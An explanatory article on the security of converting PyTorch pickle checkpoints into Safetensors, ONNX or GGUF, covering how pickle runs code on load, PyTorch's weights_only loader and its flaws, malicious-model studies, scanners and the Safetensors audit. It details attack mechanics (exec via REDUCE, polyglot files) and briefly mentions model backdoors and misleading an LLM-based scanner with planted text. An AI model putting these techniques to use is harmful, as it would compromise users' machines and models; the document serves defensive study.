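# Converting trained AI models into restricted formats for deployment: security benefits and gaps

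## Training software, deployment files and the attacks at issue

In model conversion, a team rewrites a trained AI model's file in a more restricted format before putting the model to use. Most researchers train models in Python with PyTorch, a software library that can save nearly any object a programmer creates. Because of this flexibility, a saved file can run code on the computer that opens it. Many teams therefore ship the finished model in a deployment format such as Safetensors, ONNX or GGUF, which is meant only for running the model.

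Hugging Face, which runs the main public site for sharing models, released Safetensors in September 2022 with security as its priority, according to *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on loading model files safely. GGUF followed in August 2023 and is instead designed for fast loading, especially of large language models. People choose ONNX largely because it lets them move models between different software.

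### The parts of a trained model

Wang, Chu and Crepaldi's *Export a PyTorch model to ONNX* uses a small image classifier as its example. The model takes a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels and returns a score for each of ten categories. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are stored in arrays called tensors. Two layers slide small filters across the picture, and three more combine everything they receive. The five layers have 156, 2,416, 48,120, 10,164 and 850 weights, for a total of 61,706, or about 247 kilobytes at four bytes each.

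The weights compute nothing by themselves. The model also needs a structure, which fixes the order of the layers and what happens between them. In PyTorch, that structure is a Python class. The model also needs settings, such as the picture size and the order of the ten categories, and surrounding code to decode a picture, scale the pixels and turn the highest score into a word like "cat". For a language model, the surrounding code includes a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives as input.

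Researchers want to save all of this easily. Writing objects in memory to a file is called serialization, and rebuilding them from the file is called deserialization. PyTorch does both with pickle, Python's general format, whose files contain instructions that run when loaded. *Model persistence*, a guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, lists pickle's ability to save most Python objects among its advantages. A researcher who invents a new kind of layer can save a model containing it without waiting for anyone to extend a file format.

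Training runs also stop partway through, and resuming one requires more than the weights, so researchers save a checkpoint. According to Inkawhich's PyTorch tutorial, *Saving and Loading Models* (2018), a checkpoint can also hold the number of passes through the training data, the latest error measurement and the state of the optimizer, the procedure that calculates how far to move each weight. A checkpoint is often two to three times as large as the model alone, because common optimizers store one or two extra numbers for every weight.

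### From checkpoint to server

Suppose a team has trained the classifier and wants it to sort pictures on a website. (Wang and colleagues skip the training and export the network with its random starting weights, but the steps are the same.) The team first copies the weights out of the checkpoint, because they are the only learned numbers needed to compute outputs. It leaves behind the optimizer state, the pass count and the error measurement.

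Using the weights still requires the Python class. PyTorch can save the whole model object, but even then, as Inkawhich points out, pickle stores only a path to the file that defines the class. The loading machine must have its own copy of that file, and the saved model may stop working if someone reorganises the code.

Exporting to ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) removes that need. The converter, which reads a model in one format and writes it in another, takes the model and one example input, here a random picture. It records the model's calculation as a computation graph, a network of operations and the data passed between them. It then breaks complicated operations into simpler ones and translates each into an operator, an operation from ONNX's predefined list. The weights become constants in the graph. For example, a layer that computes y = xA + c needs two operators, MatMul to multiply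 the input x by the stored weights A and Add to add the stored numbers c.

The ONNX file no longer contains the Python class, and according to scikit-learn's documentation, nobody can reconstruct the original object from it. Programmers also lose their usual debugging tools. They can't pause the class halfway through and print an intermediate result, although viewers such as Netron can draw the graph. As a final step, Wang and colleagues partly make up for this loss by running the same picture through both versions and confirming that the ten scores agree within a small tolerance.

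The server then needs a runtime, the software that loads and executes a deployed model. According to ONNX, deploying a model without conversion usually means replicating the entire training ecosystem, most often in a container, which packages a program with everything it depends on. With an ONNX file, the server needs only the runtime, which can work without Python. The website no longer needs the PyTorch 2.8.0 installation package, which takes up 887.9 megabytes according to *MiniTensor* (2026), roughly 3,600 times the size of the classifier's weights.

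Converting to Safetensors provides less of this benefit because the format holds only weights. The server still needs code that defines the model's structure and, for a model like this one, usually PyTorch.

### Why less software helps

The security case for leaving software out is older than Safetensors or GGUF. In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) examined three frameworks, or libraries for building and training models: Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, PyTorch's forerunner. They counted more than 127,000 lines of code in Caffe, 590,000 in Torch and 887,000 in TensorFlow. Caffe also relied on 137 outside libraries, TensorFlow on 97 Python modules and Torch on 48 Lua modules.

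Xiao and colleagues found dozens of flaws in these programs, partly by feeding them malformed inputs. Fifteen received entries in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software vulnerabilities. All fifteen were in third-party packages that the frameworks used, and eleven of them were in the image library OpenCV. Its code for reading BMP pictures set aside 1,024 bytes for the colour palette but took the palette's size from the picture file, so a crafted picture could make the code write past the end of that space. The researchers used such a picture to make a sample Caffe program open a remote command shell, which gave them control of the machine. A less serious flaw in the numerical library NumPy allowed a crafted sound file to hang a TensorFlow application.

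These findings support shipping less software, but only where conversion removes the flawed part. Xiao and colleagues demonstrated attacks delivered through images and audio. A server running the ONNX classifier still has to decode the images that visitors send, and if it uses a faulty copy of OpenCV to decode them, it remains vulnerable.

Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) later measured how much of the installed software goes unused in *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*. They ran 15 containers built on TensorFlow or PyTorch, logged which files each one opened during its task, and counted the rest as bloat. Bloat made up as much as 80% of a container's size and accounted for 66% to 99% of its known vulnerabilities. Code for calculating gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights, is bloat of this kind on a server that only runs trained models.

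I would not read those percentages as a forecast of what conversion saves.

Only four of the 15 containers served models, and the other 11 trained or tuned them. A flaw in a file that no program opens may be hard to exploit. Most of the reported vulnerabilities were in general-purpose packages, which can remain on a server after PyTorch is removed.

The amount of software involved has kept growing. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects, covering data collection through serving. Those projects pull in 11,508 packages, for a total of about 392 million lines of code. For every line an operator chose directly, dependencies add nearly four more. The set is far broader than the three frameworks of 2017, so comparing the two counts does not measure growth, but both show the same dependence on borrowed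 code.

### Attacks through the model file

A model file can carry an attack even when the surrounding software is up to date. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) sets out a threat model in which the attacker can create, alter and distribute model files, either by uploading one to a public site disguised as a legitimate model or by sending it to the victim privately. The attacker has no prior access to the victim's machine and cannot change its settings or loading options. The attack begins when the victim loads the file. In a conversion, the machine that opens the original checkpoint is the first at risk. The server is also at risk if someone tampers with the converted file.

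Digregorio and colleagues cite a three-month watch on Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started from 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security firm Protect AI had flagged, and found 3,757 of them named in code across 5,040 GitHub projects. A flag is weak evidence of an attack, since the model with the most references is one that Hugging Face made for software tests. More worryingly, none of the recurring usage patterns they extracted included code to verify where a model came from or clean it before use.

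The harm can take three forms. One is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. On the picture website, the attacker could use this to steal passwords or gain a foothold in the company's network. Digregorio and colleagues study only this outcome.

A model can also read or leak files without giving the attacker full control. Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhu and others showing that a model can misuse TensorFlow's own functions to access files and the network while it computes outputs.

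A malicious model may instead give bad answers without harming the machine it runs on. A backdoor is hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen input or condition. The classifier might sort every picture correctly except those with a small white square in one corner, which it always labels "cat". Ordinary weights can produce this behaviour, so a converter that accurately copies the weights also copies the backdoor.

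Protect AI's categories, which Nguyen and colleagues adopt, are close to these three but depend partly on when the malicious code runs. One category covers code that runs while a file loads, another covers unsafe operations that run while the model computes, and a third covers backdoors.

### How the formats differ

Digregorio and colleagues classify formats in two ways, one of which is by how a file represents the model. Code-based formats, such as pickle, store instructions for rebuilding a program's objects, while data-based formats store only a description or numbers, for example in JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data.

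The other distinction is how much the file contains. A self-contained format holds both the weights and the structure, so a single loading command restores the model without separate model code. A weights-only format holds only the weights, so the structure has to come from elsewhere. The two distinctions are independent. For example, PyTorch has a weights-only loading mode that still reads pickle, but its loader, the code that reads the file into memory, accepts only an allowlist of tensors and a few simple types.

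Their survey covers only the formats that five frameworks recommend, so it leaves out Safetensors and GGUF. The table classifies those two using the descriptions in Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) and the definitions above.

| Format | Representation | What the file holds | What the loading machine must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickle | Code-based | Almost any Python object, from weights to a whole model | Python, matching libraries and often the model's class |
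| Safetensors | Data-based | Weights only | Code for the structure |
| ONNX | Data-based | Self-contained: graph and weights | An ONNX runtime |
| GGUF | Data-based | Weights and metadata, including the name of a known structure | A runtime with code for that structure |
| SavedModel | Data-based | Self-contained: TensorFlow graph, weights and optional extra files | TensorFlow or a compatible runtime |
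| .keras | Data-based, but able to embed Python code | Self-contained: JSON description and weights | Keras and any custom classes |

GGUF is a borderline case. The user needs just one file, but only because the runtime already contains code for the model structure named in the file. GGUF files also often hold quantized weights, which are rounded so that each number takes fewer bits.

Weights-only formats leave out the model's structure, which must come from elsewhere. Digregorio and colleagues note that model code from an unverified source brings back the risk of arbitrary code execution. MLflow is a tool for tracking and packaging models, and its developers plan to make formats without pickle the default. However, MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format* still lists several other ways to include code with a model, including a folder of Python files saved with it.

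A data-based format is not necessarily safe, and sources disagree about SavedModel, TensorFlow's own format. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) describes it as inherently more secure than pickle because it does not directly run arbitrary Python code. Google lists it with pickle among the formats designed to include arbitrary code, and Digregorio and colleagues also judge that it permits arbitrary code execution by design. *PickleBall* takes a middle position, saying that some operations in SavedModel and ONNX can be abused in specific settings, but it reports no known real-world attacks. Much of the dispute is about what counts as code. A SavedModel graph can be dangerous without containing any Python if it can call operations that reach the victim's files. Digregorio and colleagues also found ways to run code through the JSON descriptions in .keras files and in Skops, a format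 for scikit-learn models.

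## How opening a training checkpoint can run code

A team normally has to load a PyTorch model's original checkpoint before converting it. Most of these checkpoints are ZIP archives that hold a pickle file alongside the raw tensor data. Loading runs the instructions in the pickle file, so a malicious checkpoint can run harmful code on the machine doing the conversion before the safer file exists.

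### Pickle as a stack machine

Python runs the file with an interpreter called the pickle machine, which keeps unfinished work on a stack, adding and removing items at the top. *Never a dill moment*, a guide to the problem by the security firm Trail of Bits, traces how the machine loads the list `[1, '2', {3: 4}]`. The machine puts an empty list on the stack, followed by the number 1, the text '2', an empty dictionary (Python's lookup table) and the numbers 3 and 4. The SETITEM instruction takes 3 and 4 off the stack and stores them as an entry in the dictionary. Another instruction moves the three finished items into the list. STOP ends the program, and the loader returns whatever is on top of the stack.

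Pickle has 68 instructions, according to Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin's *SafePickle* (2026). None of them can loop, test a condition or do arithmetic, but a pickle can still do damage because some instructions import or call Python functions. GLOBAL imports a function or class by name and pushes it onto the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and pushes the result.

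A tensor is not one of Python's basic types, so even a harmless checkpoint has to name a PyTorch function that can rebuild it. Programmers can choose this function for their own classes by writing a method called `__reduce__`, which returns the function and its arguments. *PickleBall* explains that Python writes the function's name and arguments into the file when saving and calls the function when loading. Pickle does not require the function to rebuild anything, so a file can name one that does something else.

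A pickle file can contain only a function's name and not its code. This limit gives little protection, because Python has a built-in function, `exec`, that runs any text as code. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this with a file that should contain one sentence for a friend. Someone has added instructions that print a harmless message. Leaving out bookkeeping, the file runs like this:

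| Instructions | What happens | Stack afterwards, top item last |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Python imports `exec` | `exec` |
| Three instructions that push and pack text | The machine prepares the line of code as an argument | `exec`, the `print` command |
| REDUCE | Python calls `exec`, and the message appears on screen | empty result |
| Push text | The machine adds the real data | empty result, the friend's sentence |
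| STOP | The loader returns the top item | |

The friend gets the original sentence, unchanged. The loader discards the empty result from `exec` because it was lower on the stack. A team loading a model might check that it has the right number of layers or still classifies test images correctly. The model can pass all these checks because they examine only the returned object, and the added code ran before the loader returned it.

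Added code can also change the model while it loads. Trail of Bits notes that these changes could depend on the time of day, the computer's name or its language setting. A checkpoint could then behave normally on a tester's laptop but differently on a server. Even a file without REDUCE is not safe, because loading it can import a Python module, which runs the module's top-level code.

A team can inspect the instructions without running them by printing them with Python's `pickletools` module. Most scanners start from a listing of this kind, but deciding which calls to allow is harder than producing the listing.

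### PyTorch's weights_only option

Python lets a programmer replace the part of the loader that looks up names, so that it refuses any name not on an allowlist. PyTorch added a loader of this type as the `weights_only` option in version 1.13, in late 2022, and made it the default in version 2.6, about two years later. With the option on, the file in the table would fail at its first step because `exec` is not on the allowlist.

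The restriction also blocks legitimate models. PickleBall selected the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files and successfully analysed 1,426. In 219, or 15.4%, at least one model used a name that `weights_only` refuses. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Many of the refused names came from ordinary libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers. Users can add names to the allowlist, but must work out for themselves which are safe.

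Some library developers turn the option off instead. Flair, a text-analysis library, turned it off because its models need names outside the list. Flair models loaded through the library therefore get the old, unrestricted behaviour, even in versions of PyTorch with the safer default.

### Two flaws in the restricted loader

In April 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, disclosed that a malicious checkpoint could run commands even with `weights_only` switched on. The flaw, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier and was fixed in version 2.6.0. The option was off by default in the affected versions, so the people who relied on it had turned it on as a precaution. The researcher who reported the flaw noted in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that PyTorch's own documentation treated the option as safe.

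The second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, became public in January 2026. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes two missing checks. The loader let a file apply SETITEM, the instruction that filled the dictionary in the earlier example, to objects that were not dictionaries. It also accepted files whose declared number of tensor elements did not match the actual number. An attacker could craft a checkpoint that exploited these gaps to corrupt the program's memory and possibly run arbitrary code. The flaw had a severity score of 8.8, and PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0.

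The second case shows why it is hard to restrict a powerful format after the fact. An allowlist controls which functions a file can import, but the two missing checks, as OSV describes them, had nothing to do with imports. The loader still has to run a general instruction language, and its developers have to anticipate every combination of instruction and object that a hostile file might contain. The designer of a new format for weights can avoid much of this work by leaving such instructions out.

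Despite these flaws, `weights_only` is still safer than ordinary loading. It stopped all 84 malicious files in the PickleBall tests, and an attacker needs a flaw in the loader to get past it, whereas a single call to `exec` is enough with ordinary loading. GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) records that the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation of the second flaw on 30 January 2026. That was only three days after publication, so the record is weak evidence about later exploitation.

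The protection also depends on updates. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page still listed the PyTorch packages in two releases of the operating system as vulnerable. One of those packages was version 2.6.0, the first PyTorch version to enable `weights_only` by default.

### How common malicious checkpoints are

The largest count comes from Protect AI, which scans Hugging Face's models. By 1 April 2025, it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. Its *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, an average of almost seven per affected model.

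Protect AI says it treats arbitrary code execution as unsafe "regardless of intent", because attackers can disguise harmful code as something ordinary. A "suspicious" label therefore means the scanner found a way for the file to run code. The label does not show that the code does harm or that anyone intended it to, so the 352,000 figure is not a count of attacks.

Confirmed cases are far rarer. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) spent three months monitoring a copy of Hugging Face kept by the financial technology company Ant Group and found 91 malicious models. They traced what suspicious code would do and reviewed the results by hand. The copy held 705,991 model repositories, about 7,800 for every malicious model. Of the 91, 76 used pickle or a closely related format, and the other 15 used Keras layers that can carry code.

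Some of the 91 were researchers' demonstrations that did no direct harm, but a research label did not mean a model was harmless. One account uploaded ten models marked "for research use", and loading them gave an outside server control of a command shell on the user's machine.

The same study shows how flagging an ordinary function can cause many false warnings. The function `getattr` fetches a named part of an object. Legitimate libraries use it to look up settings, but an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, and Hugging Face labels it unsafe. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of `getattr` in pickle models, none of which were malicious.

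Other studies also found many more warnings than attacks. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) loaded 12,973 models inside isolated containers and recorded what each one did. Their tool flagged 86, and manual review confirmed 14 as malicious. The other 72 had only opened and closed a network connection within the same machine. Nine of the 14 opened a remote command shell. The other five opened a web browser, listed files or printed a message, which looks more like testing than theft.

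Hugging Face's most serious label, "unsafe", can also be wrong. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Hugging Face had marked 21 of their pickle files "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution". The researchers read the instructions in all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, that used `getattr` for ordinary purposes.

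A team should still investigate a flagged file before loading it, and an unflagged file is not necessarily safe. Zhao and colleagues could find only attacks that their tool and reviewers recognised, so 91 is a minimum for the files they examined. The figure of one in 7,800 is also not the chance that a particular download is malicious, since people download some repositories far more often than others.

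### Defences that keep pickle

Most scanners compare the names in a pickle file with a list of dangerous or permitted functions. A list of dangerous functions is never complete, and a strict list of permitted ones flags many harmless models. A scanner may also unpack a file differently from PyTorch and miss instructions that PyTorch would run. Three recent projects take different approaches.

PickleBall is a restricted loader, like `weights_only`, but it builds a separate allowlist for each machine-learning library. It reads the library's source code, starting from the model class the user expects, and works out which other classes that model can contain and which functions Python must call to rebuild them. The resulting policy has one list of names a file may import and a much shorter list of functions the file may call.

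Python programs can change while they run, so this analysis misses some names that legitimate files need. When PickleBall finds a name that is not on its list, it puts an inert placeholder in the model and continues loading. It raises an error only if something later tries to use the placeholder. Many of the replaced items are training records that the finished model never uses, so the model often still works.

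PickleBall's results varied widely between libraries. It loaded 17 of 18 Flair models, while `weights_only` loaded none. PickleBall loaded all 76 models from Sentence Transformers, but only 15 of 51 from the current YOLO library, partly because the YOLO files used inconsistent names for the same parts. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their analysis would work. PickleBall assumes that the library is trustworthy. Ohayon and colleagues object that if an attacker has tampered with the library, PickleBall will add the attacker's functions to the allowlist.

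SafePickle, a scanner built by Ohayon and colleagues, does not need a separate policy for each library. It calculates what share of a file's instructions each type of pickle instruction makes up, then gives these shares to a classifier trained on labelled files. It ignores which functions the file refers to. The classifier takes less than a millisecond per file, and it detected all nine files that the team had built to evade other scanners.

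The best version of the classifier missed 12.5% of the malicious files in the team's own collection. That would be two misses out of 16 if the team held back a fifth of its files for testing, which fits the published percentages. A sample that small can't give a precise estimate. The same classifier wrongly flagged about 39% of the harmless models in the PickleBall team's files, which it had not trained on. PickleScan, an existing scanner that Hugging Face uses, made fewer errors of both kinds on those files, catching 97.2% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagging 7.5% of the harmless ones.

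DITTO, from Qin and colleagues, examines how a file uses each function. PyTorch or another framework unpacks the file as usual, and DITTO intercepts the pickle instructions before they run. It executes the harmless ones and replaces each risky import or call with a symbol. It then removes routine steps from the resulting record, shortening it by 89% on average, and passes the rest to a language model. The language model checks whether each call looks like part of rebuilding a model. For example, it can accept `getattr` used to find a layer's function and reject `eval` used to run a hidden line of code.

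| Defence | Measured by | Honest / malicious files | Malicious files missed | Honest files refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `weights_only` | *PickleBall* | 252 / 84 | 0% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | *PickleBall* | 252 / 84 | 0% | 20.2% |
| SafePickle, own collection | Ohayon and colleagues | 648 / 79, partly used for training | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| SafePickle, PickleBall's files | Ohayon and colleagues | 255 / 82 | 7.0% | 39.2% |
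| DITTO | Qin and colleagues | 959 / 92 | 0% | 0.7% |

DITTO has the best figures, but the rows are hard to compare. All but nine of its malicious test files came from the PickleBall team's collection, so the zeros for the two tools are not independent results. Most of those files are known attacks that were not designed to defeat either tool.

The same scanner can score very differently from one study to another. The PickleBall team found that ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner, wrongly flagged 16 of 252 benign models. Ohayon and colleagues tested it on nearly the same collection and counted every benign model as flagged. They treated any issue that ModelScan reported as a detection, which may explain much of the difference.

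DITTO's accuracy also depends on the language model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the default, it caught every malicious file in three runs but raised 20 false alarms in total. In seven of those, the model labelled the file malicious after reasoning that it was harmless. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no mistakes. With the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mainly obvious demonstrations that did no real damage. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues report one preliminary test of this, which DITTO passed.

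Restricted loaders such as PickleBall and `weights_only` block anything they do not recognise, so the user may be unable to load a harmless model. If a scanner misses something harmful, nothing blocks it when the user loads the file. For an unfamiliar checkpoint, I would therefore trust a restricted loader more and use a scanner as an additional check. PickleBall's developers warn that an attacker might still combine permitted functions in a harmful way, though they knew of no such attack.

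### Why teams still save pickle files

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to stop using pickle, and newer models seem to rely on it less. In March 2025, the PickleBall paper found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. A later study by Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories. The second figure covers only repositories created in the previous year, so it does not show that older ones have switched.

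Pickle is still used partly because resuming an interrupted training run requires the training state as well as the weights. Casey and colleagues compared common formats and found that PyTorch's pickle-based format can store that state, while ONNX and Safetensors cannot. Older programs may also need a pickle file.

A team can usually resume a run using the restricted `weights_only` loader if the checkpoint contains only tensors, numbers, text and simple collections of them. Loading can fail if the checkpoint includes whole Python objects, such as a custom scheduler or a library's settings object. Saving their settings as plain values takes more work, but the restricted loader can then read the checkpoint.

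Pickle files can also reappear after a developer has removed them. The makers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 released their weights in Safetensors, but PickleBall reports that other people trained these models further and published versions with an added pickle file of training settings. Publishers who convert an old model to Safetensors also often leave the original pickle file in the repository. By March 2025, repositories offering both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month, and the conversion did not protect anyone whose software loaded the pickle copy.

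## Storing only the weights: the Safetensors format

A Safetensors file contains tensors and a short description of each one. The format has no equivalent of pickle's GLOBAL and REDUCE instructions, so a file cannot name a function for the loader to import or call.

### The layout of a file

A Safetensors file has three parts, according to *Crate safetensors*, Hugging Face's documentation for the format's main library. The first eight bytes store the length of the header as an integer. The header comes next and lists, in JSON, each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file consists of the raw numbers, one tensor after another.

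Suppose a model has a single tensor named `fc.weight`, with two rows and three columns of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each number takes four bytes, so the six numbers take 24. The header is one line:

`{"fc.weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}`

"F32" stands for the number type. The two offsets mean that the tensor starts at byte 0 of the data section and stops just before byte 24. The line has 65 characters. According to the library's source code, Hugging Face's *tensor.rs*, the program that writes the file adds spaces until the header's length is a multiple of eight, which here means seven spaces and a length of 72. The whole file therefore takes 8 + 72 + 24 = 104 bytes:

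| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | The number 72 |
| 8–79 | The header line and seven spaces |
| 80–91 | The three numbers in the first row |
| 92–103 | The three numbers in the second row |

The header may also have an entry called `__metadata__`, where a publisher can put notes such as the model's licence. Every value in it must be text, and the loader never runs that text.

Real models have more tensors but the same layout. The picture classifier from the first section has ten tensors, two for each layer. Its header would take less than a kilobyte, compared with about 247 kilobytes for the weights.

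### What the loader checks

A file without instructions can still harm a badly written loader, for example by declaring a tensor larger than the file. The Safetensors loader therefore checks the header before it gives any numbers to the program:

| Requirement | What an attacker could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| The header is no longer than 100 million bytes | Tie up the machine with an enormous piece of JSON |
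| The header fits inside the file | Make the loader read past the end of the file |
| Each tensor starts exactly where the previous one ended | Hide data in a gap, or point many tensors at the same bytes |
| The shape, multiplied by the size of each number, equals the tensor's length in bytes | Declare more numbers than the file holds, so that a program reads outside the tensor |
| The last tensor ends at the last byte of the file | Append a second file in another format, or cut the data short to crash the program |

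The ban on overlaps limits how much memory loading a file can use. Without it, a thousand header entries could all point to the same gigabyte, and a program that copied each tensor would need a terabyte of memory. Hugging Face contrasts this with NumPy's compressed npz format, which is vulnerable to zip bombs (small files that expand to an enormous size).

The check that compares shape with length resembles one of the two checks missing from PyTorch's restricted loader in CVE-2026-24747. Safetensors needs only a few lines of code for it because the header contains both values.

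The ban on overlaps also complicates converting models that use one tensor in two places, an arrangement called tied weights. Two names in a Safetensors header can't point to the same bytes, so a converter must either store the numbers twice or drop one name and rely on the model's code to restore the link. A mistake at this step can produce a valid file but a model that gives wrong answers.

The loader checks the layout of the numbers but not their values, so a file will still load if a tensor contains infinity or NaN, the marker for an undefined result. The loader also does not enforce the documented rule that the header must begin with an opening brace. The source code contains this check, but the developers have commented it out, with a note to add it in version 0.4.0. JSON readers normally skip leading spaces, so a file whose header starts with a space probably still loads.

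### Faster loading as a reason to switch

The header also lets a program read only part of a model, which is called lazy loading. In the 104-byte example, a program that needs only the second row can go straight to byte 92 and read 12 bytes.

When a language model is too large for one graphics processor (GPU), developers split its large tensors among several. Safetensors lets each process read only the share it needs. Hugging Face reports that loading BLOOM, a large open language model, onto eight GPUs took ten minutes with ordinary PyTorch files and 45 seconds with Safetensors. Developers could also change how they divided the model without saving a separate copy of the weights for each arrangement.

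Another gain comes from memory mapping, in which the operating system makes a file appear as part of the computer's memory and fetches each piece when a program uses it. The numbers in a Safetensors file are already arranged as the program needs them, so a CPU can use them in place, whereas PyTorch's usual loader made an extra copy. The advantage is smaller on a GPU because the data must still be copied into the GPU's own memory.

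EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that helped promote the format, reported in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* that Safetensors files load around 100 times faster than PyTorch's on ordinary processors. That figure dates from 2023 and may not hold against current versions of PyTorch. It also applies only to loading, and the model doesn't compute its answers any faster afterwards.

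Some users were drawn to Safetensors mainly by its speed. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) quotes a discussion in which someone asked why anyone should use the format. A developer answered that the point was "not so much in the 'precaution'" and that the files loaded much faster into an image-generation program. A format that is both safer and faster can spread even among people who never think about malicious files.

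The work on speed also adds code. According to the PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI* (2026), the Safetensors developers have added a faster way to load files on Apple's GPUs and are working on one for Nvidia's. The new design may eventually replace the PyTorch memory mapping that the library uses. Hugging Face's documentation still lists the library at about 400 lines, compared with 210,000 for the older HDF5 format, but `tensor.rs` alone now has more than 600 lines, including comments.

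### The 2023 audit

Before making Safetensors their default, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the image-model company Stability AI paid Trail of Bits, the security firm whose guide to pickle appeared earlier, to review the library. Two consultants examined one version from 20 to 24 March 2023. They read the code, ran automated analysis tools and wrote tests that saved random tensors and checked that they loaded unchanged.

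In *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) reported ten problems, none of high severity. They rated three as medium, three as low and three as informational. They could not rate the tenth, which concerned a separate script for converting PyTorch files.

One medium-severity problem was that the loader accepted extra data after the last tensor. An attacker could use this to make a polyglot, a single file that is valid in two formats. For example, they could append a backdoored Keras model to a harmless Safetensors model, because Keras models are ZIP archives and ZIP readers accept unrelated data at the front. A tester who opened the file as Safetensors would see the harmless model, while a server that opened it as Keras would run the backdoored one. The consultants made working examples and published them inside their report, which is both a PDF and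 a ZIP archive.

Another medium-severity problem was that the loader multiplied a tensor's dimensions to find how many numbers it held without checking whether the result fitted in a 64-bit integer. If a tensor had 2³² rows and 2³² columns, the true product would be 2⁶⁴, one more than the largest value that such an integer can hold, so the result would wrap round to zero. The loader would then calculate that the tensor needed zero bytes and accept a file with no data for it.

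A program that later tried to read part of such a tensor would crash. It would probably not expose or corrupt neighbouring memory, because the library is written in Rust, which normally stops a program that reaches outside an array. Dahlgren and colleagues rated the library's memory safety "strong" but its arithmetic and handling of untrusted data "weak". The remaining medium-severity problem was that too few tests used hostile files. The existing tests ran more than 87% of the lines in the main library, but few exercised the code that should reject a bad file.

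The team also found that two loaders could read the same file differently. A malicious header might list `fc.weight` twice, with different positions. The official library rejected duplicate names, according to the audit. But Python's built-in JSON reader keeps the last entry, and a popular Go reader uses the first. Independent loaders built on these two readers could accept the same file but return different weights. A malicious model could then get past a scanner that used a different loader from the server.

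### What Hugging Face fixed

Trail of Bits checked the fixes on 26 April 2023 and counted nine of the ten problems as resolved. The loader now rejects extra data and arithmetic overflows, and the developers added tests with invalid files. They also tried to ban tensors with no elements, but reversed this because PyTorch and other libraries produce them.

Some problems counted as "resolved" because Hugging Face had documented them. In the documentation, Hugging Face now forbids duplicate names but warns that some loaders may not enforce the rule. It also states that the library does not check for infinity or NaN values.

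Hugging Face has not adopted two of the larger recommendations. The consultants advised replacing the JSON header with a simpler binary one in a later version, which would remove differences in how JSON readers interpret the same header. They also recommended starting every file with a signature, a fixed sequence of bytes that identifies the format, followed by a version number. Files still start with the header length.

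The missing signature makes polyglots easier to build. An attacker can choose a header length whose bytes match another format's signature. For example, the four bytes that open a ZIP archive encode a header length of 67,324,752, which is below the Safetensors limit of 100 million.

Hugging Face's documentation says that the ban on gaps prevents polyglots. This seems too strong, because the loader does not check the values in a tensor. An attacker could store a ZIP archive in an extra tensor of raw bytes at the end of the file. Every byte would still belong to a tensor, and the sizes would match. A program that accepts only a fixed list of tensor names might reject the extra one, but the Safetensors loader does not make this check. A server can avoid the problem by accepting only one format and never inferring the format from a file's contents.

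### What one audit can establish

The audit established that the version examined had specific flaws and that later repairs addressed most of them. It also provides some evidence that the library had no obvious way to run code from a file, since two specialists looked for a week and reported none. Dahlgren and colleagues warn that their findings are not a complete list of the library's defects. EleutherAI claims more than this in the title of its post, which says the audit "shows that safetensors is safe", but acknowledges in the post that nobody can prove the absence of flaws.

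The code has also changed since the 2023 audit. The function that contained the arithmetic problem now counts bits instead of bytes, because newer models use number types smaller than one byte. The faster loading methods did not exist at the time. The audit also did not cover third-party loaders.

The best reason to trust the format is that it provides no way to call a function, which anyone can confirm by reading the short specification, without relying on the audit. To run code through a Safetensors file, an attacker needs a bug in the loader or in the program that uses the tensors.

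### Adoption on Hugging Face

Owners of older models were slow to adopt Safetensors. Casey, Damian and colleagues studied 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that predated the format's release in September 2022 and were still being updated in 2024. Of the 4,889 recorded changes to model files, only 418 (9%) added Safetensors files. PyTorch's pickle-based format was still the most common in the sample in 2024.

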